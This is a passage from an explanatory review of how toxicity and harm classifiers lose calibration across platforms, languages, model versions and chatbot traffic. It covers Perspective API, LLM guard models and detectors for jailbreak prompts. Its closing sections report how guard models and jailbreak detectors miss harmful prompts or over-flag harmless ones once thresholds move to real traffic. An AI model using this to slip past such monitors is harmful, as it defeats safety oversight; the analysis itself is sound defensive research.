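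Label shift doesn't have this weakness, because if it holds for texts, it also holds for their scores. The assumption that people would label every text as before fits toxicity better, but it can fail for scores because a scorer reduces each text to one number. Tasche's theorem also covers only targets whose kinds of text all occur in the source. If the source contains no chatbot replies, we can't use its labels to measure directly how often people find such replies harmful.

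Some changes in the mix of texts don't affect calibration. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (Dong, Jiang and Yang, 2026) shows that the calibration curve stays the same if and only if the texts at each score have the same average chance of being harmful in both domains. If insults about football replaced insults about politics among the texts scoring 0.6, and 80% of both were harmful, a score of 0.6 would mean the same as before. But the developer can't check this condition from the scores, because it depends on how harmful each kind of text is.

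### How much the wrong assumption costs

Wu and Resnick tested both assumptions on simulated data, where they knew every label. In one pair of domains, the densities were stable while the share of positive labels rose from 20% to 60%. In another pair, the calibration curve was stable while high scores became more common. They simulated a strong and a weak scorer for each pair, with 20,000 items in each domain. They fitted the source domain's calibration curve to at most 2,000 labelled items, then estimated the share of positives in the target domain under each assumption.

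| What was really stable | Scorer | True share | Estimate assuming stable densities | Estimate assuming a stable curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Densities | strong | 60% | 60% | 53% |
| Densities | weak | 60% | 61% | 24% |
| Curve | strong | 60% | 63% | 58% |
| Curve | weak | 33% | 98% | 33% |

With the matching assumption, every estimate was within two points of the truth, even for the weak scorer. With the wrong assumption, estimates were off by 3 to 7 points for the strong scorer and 36 to 65 points for the weak one.

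The estimate of 24% is so low because it leaves out the change in the base rate. Going from 20% to 60% positives multiplies the odds at every score by six, but the fixed curve keeps the old odds. This matters less for a strong scorer, because most items already have a probability close to 0 or 1, which multiplying the odds by six barely changes. A weak scorer gives many items intermediate probabilities, where the same factor can turn 20% into 60%.

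The 98% estimate has the opposite cause. In that simulation, positive items in the source had an average score of about 0.42 and negative items about 0.38, but the average score in the target was 0.61. No mixture of the two groups has such a high average, so the closest fit consisted almost entirely of positives. A developer could notice this error because even the best mixture fits the target's scores badly. A similar check would not reveal an error in the 24% estimate, because a stable curve is compatible with any distribution of scores.

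The two "weak" scorers also differ in how well they rank texts. The one behind the 98% is barely better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.54. The parameters of the one behind the 24% imply an AUROC of 0.88, close to the 0.90 that Vidgen and colleagues measured for Perspective on tweets. The strong scorer it is paired with has an AUROC above 0.99. A harm classifier that ranks texts about as well as Perspective did could therefore make the larger kind of error.

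The matching assumption works for both strong and weak scorers, so Wu and Resnick suggest running two independent scorers under each assumption and preferring the assumption under which the scorers' estimates agree. Their comparison of two versions of Perspective on social media comments favored a stable curve. The check isn't conclusive, because two scorers that both confuse banter with insults can agree on the same wrong number.

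### When the label itself changes

The cases so far involve texts that people would label as before. Under concept shift, the labels change because of new rules, annotators or norms. The texts and their scores can stay the same, so the shift may not be detectable from unlabelled data.

A rule change can affect many labels at once. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 50,000 posts from the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu, which moderators had sorted into four levels of risk for stirring up hostility between men and women. A policy revision with detailed exemptions then changed the labels of 10,000 posts without any change to their content. A fine-tuned model's precision, averaged across the four levels, fell from 77.2% to 65.1%. If a revision flips a fifth of all yes-or-no labels, the calibration curve can move by up to 20 percentage points on average.

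Labels also depend on how much context annotators see. The crowd workers who labelled the news comments in Yue and Vance's study saw each comment on its own, and they called 7.2% of one set of replies toxic. A different group of raters, who saw the same replies together with the comments they answered, called only 1.2% toxic. A classifier calibrated to the original labels would give these replies an average score six times the toxic rate in the new labels. Because the raters also differed, the added context may not explain the whole difference.

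*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) measured how much toxicity ratings depend on who gives them, using three groups of US raters: people who identified as African American, people who identified as LGBTQ, and a control group who identified as neither. Five raters from each group judged each of 25,500 news comments on a four-point toxicity scale. The African American group's average rating differed from the control group's by at least one point on 12.4% of the comments, and the LGBTQ group's did so on 12.5%.

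Some of this disagreement is chance, because five ratings give only a rough average. If individual ratings of a comment have a standard deviation of one point, there is a more than 10% chance that the average ratings of two random panels of five from the same group will differ by at least one point. These chance differences add noise to the labels without moving the calibration curve in a consistent direction. The disagreements also went both ways. Overall, the control group's odds of giving a more toxic rating were only about 4% lower than the LGBTQ group's and didn't differ significantly from the African American group's. The choice between these groups would matter little for a platform's average toxicity, but it could matter a lot for particular comments. About 71% of the comments with large disagreements mentioned one of the identities in the study, compared with about half of those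 with no disagreement.

In the ratings that Li and colleagues collected, people disagreed most about prompts at middle to high levels of harm, roughly 0.4 to 0.8, which is also where a developer might place a threshold. People with more experience of online toxicity tended to give higher ratings, while more educated people tended to give lower ones. But traits like these explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, compared with 27% for features of the prompts. Replacing one broad group of annotators with another might therefore change the average rating only slightly but change many decisions about borderline prompts.

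Some guard models make this uncertainty explicit. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), safety policies are inconsistent across datasets and guard models, and Qwen3Guard labels an input "Controversial" when its classification could reasonably depend on the context or policy. Developers still need to decide how their own policy treats these inputs.

### Why unlabelled data can't guarantee calibration

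Several of these changes can happen at once. Afrin and Shihab calibrated eight LLM judges on one of eight tasks, such as mathematics or summarization, and then applied them to the others. Adding an EM correction for label shift made the average Brier score 0.023 worse than with the raw scores, although the margin of error included zero. It made 49% of the 448 transfers worse. The same correction helped when they simulated pure label shift. Importance weighting, which gives more weight to source examples that resemble the target, made almost no difference because the tasks had so little text in common.

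Afrin and Shihab also prove that no procedure that uses only labelled source data and unlabelled target data can guarantee calibration in the target. Without some restriction on how the target's labels depend on its texts and scores, every procedure has a calibration error of at least 1/4 in some case.

Suppose every text in the target is identical and gets the same score. Each copy has a 0.25 probability of being labelled harmful on platform A and 0.75 on platform B, where readers are stricter. The source data and the unlabelled target data are the same in both cases, so the procedure must return the same probability for both platforms. If it returns 0.5, it is wrong by 0.25 on each, and any other answer is wrong by more than 0.25 on one of them.

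Corrections without target labels can still work, but their success depends on an assumption that the unlabelled data can't confirm. Knowing the target's true base rate wouldn't confirm it either. In another of Afrin and Shihab's examples, half the items score 1/4 and half score 3/4, and half of all items are positive. If the scores are calibrated, the error is 0. But if items that score 1/4 are positive 3/4 of the time and items that score 3/4 are positive 1/4 of the time, every score is off by 1/2, even though the base rate and the distribution of scores are the same.

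## Do toxicity scores mean the same on every platform, in every language and every year?

To check whether a scorer is still calibrated in a new domain, researchers have to label text from that domain and compare the labels with the scores. Perspective API is the best-documented case because so many people relied on it. Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* reports more than 1,000 partners and almost two billion uses a day. Hartmann and colleagues' survey counted 83 papers that tested Perspective as a baseline, 50 that used it to measure online discussions and 18 that critiqued it, in addition to those that used it on language models or their training data.

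### What Jigsaw fitted the score to

Rieder and Skop (2021), in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, used interviews and published documents to reconstruct how Jigsaw built the toxicity model. Crowd workers rated comments, some of them from Wikipedia's discussion pages, on a four-point scale from "not toxic" to "very toxic". At least ten workers rated each comment, without seeing the conversation around it. The New York Times also shared 16 million moderated comments, but Jigsaw used these for separate models, such as one that estimates whether the newspaper's moderators would reject a comment.

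The workers' instructions were broader than the public definition of toxicity. Workers were to label a comment toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, *or* if it was otherwise likely to make someone leave a discussion. The public definition requires both. A rude joke that was unlikely to make anyone leave could be labeled toxic in the training data but fall outside the public definition.

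Jigsaw later moved to a single model for many languages. In *A New Generation of Perspective API*, Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) trained it on 38 million records derived from text that Perspective's clients sent to the service, so that text became the source domain. They translated the records into several languages and had annotators label them. Most of the records were in English.

Jigsaw also described the scores in two conflicting ways. According to documentation that a user quoted on GitHub, a score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" indicates that 8 out of 10 people would find the comment toxic. But according to Vidgen and colleagues, Jigsaw normalised the scores on its half-toxic reference set using isotonic regression, which fits a rising step curve from a model's raw outputs to the observed shares of toxic texts. After that step, a score of 0.8 should mean that 80% of the reference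 texts with that score are toxic, not that 80% of readers would find each one toxic. Vidgen and colleagues understood the purpose of normalisation as keeping a moderator's threshold of 0.8 useful when Jigsaw updates the model.

Hartmann and colleagues report that the service scored long texts on only their first 501 characters and that its documentation didn't mention this limit.

### The same score on Reddit, Twitter/X and YouTube

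Wu and Resnick measured Perspective's calibration curve on three platforms. They collected comments on the same news stories in August 2021 and sampled 1,144 from Reddit, 1,154 from Twitter/X and 1,162 from YouTube, oversampling some score ranges. Five US crowd workers who had passed a qualification test judged each comment, and the majority judgment became its label.

All three curves lay below the diagonal, so on every platform fewer than half of the comments that scored 0.5 were toxic. The share was highest on YouTube. The curves had similar shapes, so a single correction for all three platforms would have removed much, but not all, of the error.

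These raters saw less toxicity than the "8 out of 10 people" reading implies, and the use of majority votes doesn't explain the gap. If that reading were right, majority votes would lift the curve above the diagonal at high scores, but it stayed below.

Jigsaw's half-toxic reference set could explain much of this. If platforms differ only in their share of toxic comments (label shift), a score of 0.5 calibrated on a half-toxic set corresponds to a probability of toxicity equal to the platform's base rate. Wu and Resnick estimated that 12.9% of comments were toxic on YouTube in 2022, 9.4% on Twitter/X and 7.8% on Reddit. Base rates like these would put every calibration curve below the diagonal, with YouTube's the highest at a score of 0.5. Wu and Resnick didn't test this explanation, and the definition of toxicity may also have contributed. Their raters used the published wording, under which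 a rude comment is toxic only if it is also likely to make readers leave the discussion.

A different panel of raters could have moved all three curves. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. People who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to flag a random comment as toxic. Wu and Resnick recruited raters in the same way for all three platforms, so the choice of raters is less likely to distort their comparison between platforms than the height of the curves.

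The 2022 estimates come from a larger collection of more than 4,000 comments a day from each platform. Wu and Resnick took the same number of comments from each platform for every story, so that a controversial story with thousands of comments on one platform couldn't distort the comparison. They then estimated the weekly share of toxic comments in three ways. Adding up the raw scores gave figures that were far too high on every platform. As in their simulations, one of the other methods assumed that the calibration curve had not changed since August 2021, and the other assumed that the distributions of scores among toxic and harmless comments had not changed.

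The choice between those two methods changed the order of the platforms. Towards the end of 2022, Twitter/X was more toxic than Reddit under the assumption of a stable curve, but less toxic under the assumption of stable distributions. A fixed curve dampens any change in the scores, because even the lowest-scoring comments keep some probability of being toxic. Fixed distributions amplify it, because a modest change in the average score then implies a large change in the mix of toxic and harmless comments. So when scores fell, the second method's estimates fell further, and on Twitter/X they fell far enough to reverse the ranking. Sampling error was small by comparison, so collecting more unlabelled comments wouldn't have settled the order.

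Vidgen and colleagues tested Perspective and a hate speech classifier by Davidson and colleagues on tweets sent to British election candidates. Even at the Davidson classifier's highest scores, the estimated probability that a tweet was hateful never exceeded 0.4. An operator therefore could not have set a threshold on its scores that removed only tweets that were probably hateful.

### A shifted scale or the wrong order?

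If only the scale of the scores shifts between languages, as with the squeezed scores in the ten-text example, a separate threshold for the affected language restores the old decisions. But if the scorer ranks harmless sentences above real insults, no threshold can separate them.

German is the most thoroughly tested language. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2024) scored about 1.2 million German tweets on COVID-19 vaccines for toxicity, then scored their English machine translations. The median score was 0.132 in German and 0.012 in English. In a sample of 10,000 of these tweets, a threshold of 0.7 would have removed ten times as many in German as in English translation.

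Machine translation might soften insults, so Nogara and colleagues ran two checks. Italian tweets scored almost the same before and after translation into English, which suggests that translation alone doesn't lower scores much. They also translated 10,000 Italian tweets into both German and English, and the German versions again scored higher. Both versions were translations, so lost swearwords can't explain that gap. The opening summaries of Wikipedia articles, which are rarely rude in any language, also scored higher in German.

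The scale had clearly shifted, but the scores also had a fault that a new threshold can't fix. More than 10% of all scores for tweets from German-speaking countries took one of a few values, repeated to eight decimal places. Tweets with the same score fall on the same side of any threshold, however much they differ. Nogara and colleagues looked for particular words or characters that might trigger these values and found none.

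Perspective could still rank German messages by toxicity to some extent. In an earlier comparison that Nogara and colleagues cite, it had an F1 score (precision and recall combined) of 53.5% on German Telegram messages, against 54.8% for a classifier built for that purpose. A separate threshold for German would therefore probably have removed many of the extra flags, but it would not have made Perspective particularly accurate.

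Scores can also be too low. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2021 test in which Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. One pair of words can't show whether Perspective could distinguish the insult from ordinary Hindi. If ordinary Hindi sentences scored 0.01, a low threshold would catch the insult, but if they also scored 0.10, no threshold would separate them. Perspective now supports Hindi, but Rieder and Skop don't include it in their list of the languages that Jigsaw had added by 2021, so the 0.10 may come from a model that had seen little Hindi.

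Other failures occur when a classifier scores harmless text higher than real insults. In Jigsaw's early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic because identity terms occurred more often in the toxic training comments than in the harmless ones. Raising the threshold enough to clear such sentences would also have cleared real insults with lower scores. Jigsaw instead changed the model. It chose 51 identity terms and added Wikipedia articles containing them to the training data as harmless examples.

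Hartmann and colleagues also cite a comparison between Perspective scores and human judgments of incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress. No threshold gave an F1 above 33%, partly because political incivility and toxicity aren't the same thing.

Dialects blur the distinction between a shifted scale and a wrong ranking. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective disproportionately flags African-American English, as do several academic classifiers. Suppose Perspective ranked texts in this dialect correctly but scored each one 0.2 too high. Within the dialect, only the scale would be shifted. But on a platform where people write in several dialects, harmless African-American English would score above mild insults in other dialects, so the overall ranking would be wrong. Using a separate threshold for African-American English would require the platform to guess each writer's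 dialect, and some guesses would be wrong. Jigsaw didn't document who its annotators were, so outsiders can't determine whether the over-flagging comes from the annotators, their instructions or the choice of texts.

### The same text in a later year

Wu and Resnick noticed in their weekly data that Perspective's scores for many comments dropped sharply in May 2022. They treated the service before and after the drop as two different classifiers and scored their labelled comments with both. Jigsaw numbered Perspective's releases, such as TOXICITY@6 in August 2018, but Hartmann and colleagues note that users couldn't choose which version scored their texts and that Jigsaw kept no changelog. Jigsaw announced updates only in an online group, and said it could not announce all of them there.

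With the new version, the same score corresponded to a higher probability of toxicity, though that probability was still lower than the score. The scores were therefore better calibrated on these comments than before, but they could not be compared with older scores. A researcher who added up raw scores would have seen an apparent drop in toxicity on three platforms in the same week.

Estimates that assumed stable distributions fell sharply at the same moment. Estimates that assumed a stable calibration curve rose slightly on Reddit and YouTube and fell slightly on Twitter/X. People's behavior probably didn't change that week, so Wu and Resnick prefer to assume a stable calibration curve when measuring toxicity.

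Jigsaw's normalisation could not have prevented such a break. It fixes what a score means only on the reference set, so two versions whose scores match there can still score the same Reddit comment differently if they handle banter or sarcasm in different ways.

*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of such updates on two widely used benchmarks. The first was RealToxicityPrompts, about 100,000 sentences from web pages, each split in two so that a language model can be given the first half to continue. Its creators had scored the sentences with Perspective by September 2020 and chosen 25,000 from each quarter of the scale. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the sentences in February 2023.

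| Toxicity score | Sentences in 2020 | Sentences in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 25,000 | 48,600 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 25,000 | 25,796 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 25,000 | 19,719 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 25,000 | 5,228 |

The sentences were the same, so the whole change came from the scorer. Almost four fifths of the top group had dropped out. The number of prompts that scored above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. Pozzobon and colleagues report this as a net reduction of 49%, although their counts give 46%.

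About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way. A change of scale alone can't cause both, because if the new score always rises with the old one, all prompts that cross a fixed threshold cross it in the same direction. The updates therefore also changed how some texts ranked against each other, and no table for converting old scores to new ones could reproduce all the old labels.

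The second benchmark was HELM, which Stanford researchers use to compare language models. It measures toxicity by having each model continue prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and counting the share of continuations that Perspective scores above 0.5. HELM kept the scores from the day each model was tested, so newer models were scored by a different version of Perspective than older ones. In April 2023 Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the saved continuations of all 37 models. The toxic share changed for 13 models and the rank changed for 24, so at least 11 changed rank even though their own toxic share stayed the same. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd when its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%.

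A change of 1.7 percentage points was enough to move a model twelve places because the models were so close together. The least toxic models hardly moved, and anyone choosing between the top and the bottom of the list would have made the same decision. But HELM had been running for only about six months, and papers often compare results that are years apart.

Mixing old and new scores can also make a model look safer than it is. Many researchers kept the 2020 scores for the prompts and obtained new scores only for the continuations. Their "toxic prompts" then included thousands that the new version scored as harmless, and models produce fewer toxic continuations for those prompts. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored both the prompts and the continuations, the measured toxicity of the models rose, especially on toxic prompts. They recommend rescoring every text in an experiment with the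 same version, which will be impossible once the service closes.

### One threshold for eight platforms and three decades

In 2024, Avalle and colleagues also used Perspective, reporting in *Nature* that longer conversations are more toxic on eight platforms and over three decades. They applied a single threshold throughout, then checked the result with two other classifiers, Detoxify and IMSYPP.

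When a threshold means something different on each platform, some comparisons become less reliable than others. Yue and Vance prove that if a scorer's errors don't depend on a comment's position in a conversation, the measured trend equals the true trend multiplied by the true positive rate (TPR) minus the false positive rate (FPR). Suppose toxicity really rises by 1 percentage point with each doubling of a conversation's length on two platforms. If the scorer has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 10% on the first platform, the measured rise there would be 0.7 points. If the rates are 50% and 20% on the second, the measured rise would be 0.3 points. Both trends would still be upward, but the first would wrongly look steeper. The finding that long conversations are more toxic can therefore be much more robust to poor calibration than a comparison of toxicity levels between platforms or decades.

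Errors that vary with the length of a conversation are more serious than errors that don't, and comparing scores with those of other classifiers is meant to expose them. This check is weaker if the classifiers make the same mistakes. Detoxify was trained on data published by Jigsaw, which develops Perspective, so it probably shares some of Perspective's errors.

Avalle and colleagues used two classifiers as checks. Yue and Vance tested both on their own news comments, where crowd labels show the actual trend. The table shows how much the share of toxic comments in a reply thread changes each time the thread's length doubles. A matched threshold is set so that the classifier flags 7.6% of comments, the same share the crowd flagged.

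| Who or what labels the comments | Change per doubling, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Crowd majority | +0.15 |
| Detoxify, threshold 0.6 | +0.06 |
| Detoxify, matched threshold | +0.22 |
| IMSYPP, its most likely class | +0.35 |
| IMSYPP, matched threshold | −0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, matched threshold | +0.24 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, threshold 0.5 | +1.28 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, its own verdict | +1.93 |

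The crowd's labels support the direction of the finding, but the effect is small. Toxicity would rise by about three quarters of a percentage point from a thread of 2 comments to one of 64. The size of the effect varies by classifier, and IMSYPP reverses its direction at one of two settings. Changing only the threshold made Detoxify's trend more than three times as steep and Qwen's five times as steep. If a threshold of 0.6 is in effect stricter on one platform than on another, the trends on those platforms can differ for the same reason. These figures don't show that the *Nature* result is wrong, because they come from reply threads on one type of site, while Avalle and colleagues compared whole comment sections.

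*Tracking Patterns in Toxicity and Antisocial Behavior Over User Lifetimes* (Blumer and Kleinberg, 2024) used Perspective's severe toxicity score to study nearly 500 million comments from Reddit and Wikipedia over 14 years. Before about 2013, users became less toxic the longer they stayed on either site, and after that, more toxic. The share of a user's Reddit comments that other users voted down, a check that doesn't depend on a text classifier, showed the same reversal about two years later. Votes also reflect disagreement and unfunny jokes, but they don't change when Jigsaw retrains Perspective.

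The two sites' scores came from different versions of Perspective. Someone else scored the Wikipedia comments before 2018, while Blumer and Kleinberg scored the Reddit comments between August 2023 and February 2024. This difference doesn't affect trends within either site, but it would affect a comparison of their average toxicity, because the 2022 update alone lowered many scores.

### When language models replace the classifier

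Jigsaw stopped accepting new Perspective users after February 2026, ahead of the tool's closure on December 31. It cites falling demand for a separate tool as one reason for closing and offers no help with migration. After the closure, nobody can score new texts with Perspective or rescore old ones to check earlier results. Hartmann and colleagues have archived its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 public datasets. A team that moves to another scorer can run it on those texts and compare the scores, but the archive doesn't show how Perspective would have scored texts from the team's own platform.

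The replacements have similar weaknesses. Detoxify covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's eighteen. OpenAI's moderation service offers a model name that always points to the latest version, so the model can change without the user doing anything. Open-weight guard models avoid that problem because users can download and keep them. But many take a written policy as part of their input, so their scores depend on how each team words its policy.

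General-purpose language models are the other obvious successors. Yue and Vance asked seven of them the same question as the crowd and compared their labels with the crowd's. The share of comments labelled toxic varied widely. The crowd labelled 7.6% of comments toxic, Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled 22%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 labelled 27% and Qwen2.5-7B labelled 57%. If a platform switched from one of these models to another, its measured toxicity rate could double even if its users behaved the same.

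A shifted scale explains part of this. Yue and Vance also asked the two Claude models to rate a sample of the comments from 0 to 100 under Perspective's definition, and flagged only the highest-rated 7.6%. That removed about two thirds of the false rise in toxicity from one level of replies to the next. Flagging fewer comments made most of the difference for Sonnet, while the new question was the main reason for Haiku's improvement. Even with 20% of comments flagged, Haiku's false rise was less than half as large as with its original answers.

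The remaining third is a ranking error. Even with matched thresholds, all seven models flagged harmless comments with four or more uses of "you" or a related word 3.3 to 5.1 times as often as harmless comments with none. Showing a model the comment that a reply answers didn't help, and Haiku's false rise among replies grew from 1.29 to 1.59 percentage points per level.

Haiku made the same mistake on other platforms. Yue and Vance asked it the same question that each site's annotators had answered, such as whether a comment on a Wikipedia discussion page was a personal attack. Among comments that the annotators had cleared, Haiku flagged those with "you" more often than those without it, by 7.8 percentage points on Wikipedia and 5.4 points on Reddit. It didn't do this in conversations between people and chatbots, where nearly every message addresses the other party.

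Choosing the model that agrees best with human labels doesn't solve the problem. Yue and Vance measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when two sets of labels are identical. With matched thresholds, kappa with the crowd's labels was 0.31 for Haiku's ratings and 0.26 for those of Google's Gemma 3 27B. But toxicity fell by 0.16 points per level of replies in the crowd's labels and by 0.22 in Gemma's ratings, and rose by 0.23 in Haiku's. Even with a kappa of 0.9, far above anything they measured, a labeller's ratings could show a trend anywhere between a fall of 1.30 points and a rise of 1.65.

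## Does a harm classifier's threshold hold on chatbot traffic?

Developers built Perspective and similar services for online comments. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* that conversations with chatbots look different. In 2023 researchers released ToxicChat, a dataset of prompts that real users had sent to a chatbot, so developers could test moderation tools on them. Of the 9,743 ToxicChat prompts that Sadhu and colleagues used, 7.2% were toxic, compared with 31% to 68% of the texts in six other safety datasets.

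A threshold picked on a benchmark will therefore have lower precision on such prompts, even if its TPR and FPR stay the same. In most experiments on real users' prompts, the FPR rises too.

### From the next word to a score

A guard model writes its verdict as text. It reads its instructions, the user's message and, if it is checking a reply, the chatbot's answer. It then writes a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". Before writing, it computes a logit for every word in its vocabulary, an unbounded number that is higher for likelier words. Developers get a score by comparing only the two verdict words:

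P(unsafe) = e^z(unsafe) ÷ (e^z(unsafe) + e^z(safe))

where z is a word's logit. If "unsafe" has a logit of 3 and "safe" has a logit of 1, the score is 0.88. Only the difference between the two logits matters, so logits of 8 and 6 give the same score. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the system flags a text whenever "unsafe" has the higher logit.

The score is always between 0 and 1, but it may not be calibrated, because the guard was trained only to output the correct word on its training data.

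### How far off the scores are

Liu and colleagues measured the calibration of nine open guard models on seven sets of prompts and four sets of chatbot replies, though three of the models only classify replies. They calculated expected calibration error (ECE) from each model's confidence in its own verdict, so a prompt with an unsafe score of 0.1 counts as a "safe" verdict with 90% confidence.

| Guard model | Average ECE on prompts | Lowest and highest | Average ECE on replies | Lowest and highest |
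|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.285 | 0.090–0.681 | 0.227 | 0.142–0.291 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.229 | 0.122–0.347 | 0.232 | 0.128–0.299 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.161 | 0.076–0.334 | 0.240 | 0.111–0.323 |
| Aegis-Guard Defensive | 0.227 | 0.080–0.505 | 0.261 | 0.181–0.309 |
| Aegis-Guard Permissive | 0.220 | 0.082–0.594 | 0.194 | 0.152–0.256 |
| WildGuard | 0.144 | 0.044–0.338 | 0.188 | 0.128–0.233 |
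| HarmBench (Llama) | – | – | 0.280 | 0.151–0.525 |
| HarmBench (Mistral) | – | – | 0.178 | 0.131–0.256 |
| MD-Judge | – | – | 0.114 | 0.077–0.177 |

Every guard's average ECE is above 0.1, and the same guard's ECE can be several times higher on one dataset than on another. A guard's average is also a poor predictor of its calibration on real users' prompts, such as those in ToxicChat. WildGuard had the lowest average ECE on prompts, but its ECE on ToxicChat was 0.198, the second highest of the six guards. Aegis-Guard Permissive had the lowest ECE on ToxicChat, at 0.082, despite an average of 0.220.

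The guards were mostly overconfident. On one set of prompts, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard all gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence. But WildGuard was mostly underconfident on a set of adversarial prompts, where it had an F1 of 92.8% and an ECE of 0.349. That F1 implies that at least 86.6% of the verdicts were correct, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.134 of the ECE. The rest must come from correct verdicts given with too little confidence.

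Calibration on chatbot replies also depends on which chatbot wrote them. Liu and colleagues split one set of replies by chatbot and kept ten chatbots with enough examples. WildGuard's ECE ranged from 0.092 on replies from Qwen to 0.373 on replies from Koala, and every guard's highest ECE was at least 1.8 times its lowest. Some of this spread is probably noise, since each chatbot supplied only part of one dataset. Liu and colleagues suggest that guards do better if their training data includes replies from many chatbots. WildGuard's training data did, and its F1 was at least 80% for all ten chatbots, but its ECE varied more than most other guards' did.

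A reply's score can also depend on the prompt. Liu and colleagues replaced chatbots' replies with a single space, which can't be harmful, and had the Llama Guard models classify it. Llama Guard 3 gave "safe" an average probability of 63% after safe prompts and 16% after unsafe ones. If real replies behave similarly, a rise in harmful requests would push up the harm scores of harmless replies, including refusals. At a fixed threshold, the false positive rate would then rise even though no reply had become worse.

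### Corrections without labels from the target

Liu and colleagues tried three ways to correct the scores without retraining the guards or labelling the target texts.

Temperature scaling divides both logits by a constant *T*. With *T* = 2, the difference between the logits in the example falls from 2 to 1, and the score falls from 0.88 to 0.73. Liu and colleagues used XSTest, a small labelled set of prompts, to choose *T* for each guard, then applied that value to the other datasets.

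Contextual calibration needs no labels. The developer runs the guard on an empty input, treats any difference between the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" as bias, and divides the guard's probabilities on real inputs by those from the empty input. Batch calibration instead estimates the bias from the guard's average output on a batch of unlabelled texts from the target domain.

On prompts, contextual calibration lowered the average expected calibration error (ECE) of five of the six guards, but by at most 0.029. On replies, it raised the average ECE of seven of the nine guards, while temperature scaling lowered it for eight of the nine, by 0.005 to 0.033. No correction brought any guard's average ECE below 0.1.

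Contextual calibration, which divides a classifier's probabilities by those it gives an empty prompt, can make calibration worse. WildGuard gives an empty prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the correction multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 0.995/0.005 = 199. After rescaling the two results to add up to 1, an unsafe score of 0.01 would become 0.67. The correction brought WildGuard's ECE close to zero on two datasets that contain only harmful requests, because calling everything unsafe is correct there. On ToxicChat, it raised the ECE from 0.198 to 0.390. An empty prompt is safe, so WildGuard's confidence about it was reasonable and there was little bias to remove.

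Batch calibration raised the average ECE on prompts for all six guards. Liu and colleagues suspect that label shift is the cause. If every prompt in a batch is harmful, a good guard's average unsafe score will be high, and batch calibration removes this as if it were bias. On one dataset of only harmful prompts, Llama Guard 3's ECE rose from 0.076 to 0.249.

When a classifier chooses between two verdict words, all three corrections keep the scores in the same order. Temperature scaling multiplies the difference between the two logits by a positive constant, and the other two corrections add a constant to it. If an operator sets the threshold to meet a false-alarm budget, the system will therefore flag the same texts with or without the correction. Better probabilities don't help keep false alarms within that budget on new traffic.

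### A 5% budget on real users' prompts

Tehabsim and colleagues tested directly whether such a budget carries over. They studied five detectors for prompts meant to make a chatbot break its safety rules, using four open chatbots with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Four detectors use the chatbot's internal signals. MTK, for example, compares a prompt's activations with those of stored harmless and harmful examples. The fifth, windowed perplexity, measures how unexpected the wording is.

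They set each threshold for a 5% FPR on 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then counted false alarms on 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat and 500 from WildChat. Finally, they reset the thresholds using about 1,000 other ToxicChat prompts. The table gives the results for Llama 2. The detection rate is the average TPR over twelve families of harmful prompts.

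| Detector | FPR on ToxicChat | FPR on WildChat | Detection rate | ToxicChat FPR after reset | Detection rate after reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 20.0% | 96.5% | 5.4% | 57.0% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 23.2% | 95.4% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 9.6% | 77.5% | 4.4% | 69.7% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 10.0% | 62.0% | 4.4% | 48.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 15.6% | 34.3% | 6.0% | 25.2% |

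MTK's FPR on ToxicChat ranged from 11.6% to 27.2% across the four chatbots, instead of the planned 5%. On Llama 2, the original threshold caught 96.5% of harmful prompts but also flagged almost a quarter of harmless ones. Resetting the threshold brought the FPR back to about 5%, but MTK then caught 57% of the harmful prompts.

A threshold based on 200 prompts can miss its target by chance. Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that chance alone should rarely push the FPR above about 9%, but most combinations of detector and chatbot exceeded that. When they set MTK's threshold on the same number of ToxicChat prompts, the FPR was lower than with the Dolly threshold, so the small sample doesn't explain the gap. Hidden attacks in the WildChat data don't explain it either, because removing prompts with obvious signs of an attack made little difference.

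The false positive rate (FPR) is too high partly because Dolly prompts were also among the harmless examples used to build MTK and the linear probe. These two detectors therefore give Dolly prompts unusually low scores, so a threshold set on Dolly is too low for other prompts. But GradSafe and windowed perplexity don't use Dolly in this way, and their FPR was also too high on all four chatbots. Real users' prompts probably differ enough from curated ones to get higher scores from almost any detector.

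A threshold set on another dataset can also flag too little chatbot traffic. On Mistral, HiddenDetect's threshold set on Dolly gave a false positive rate of only 2.6% on ToxicChat and 1.6% on WildChat. Resetting the threshold raised the detection rate there from 3.7% to 9.4%.

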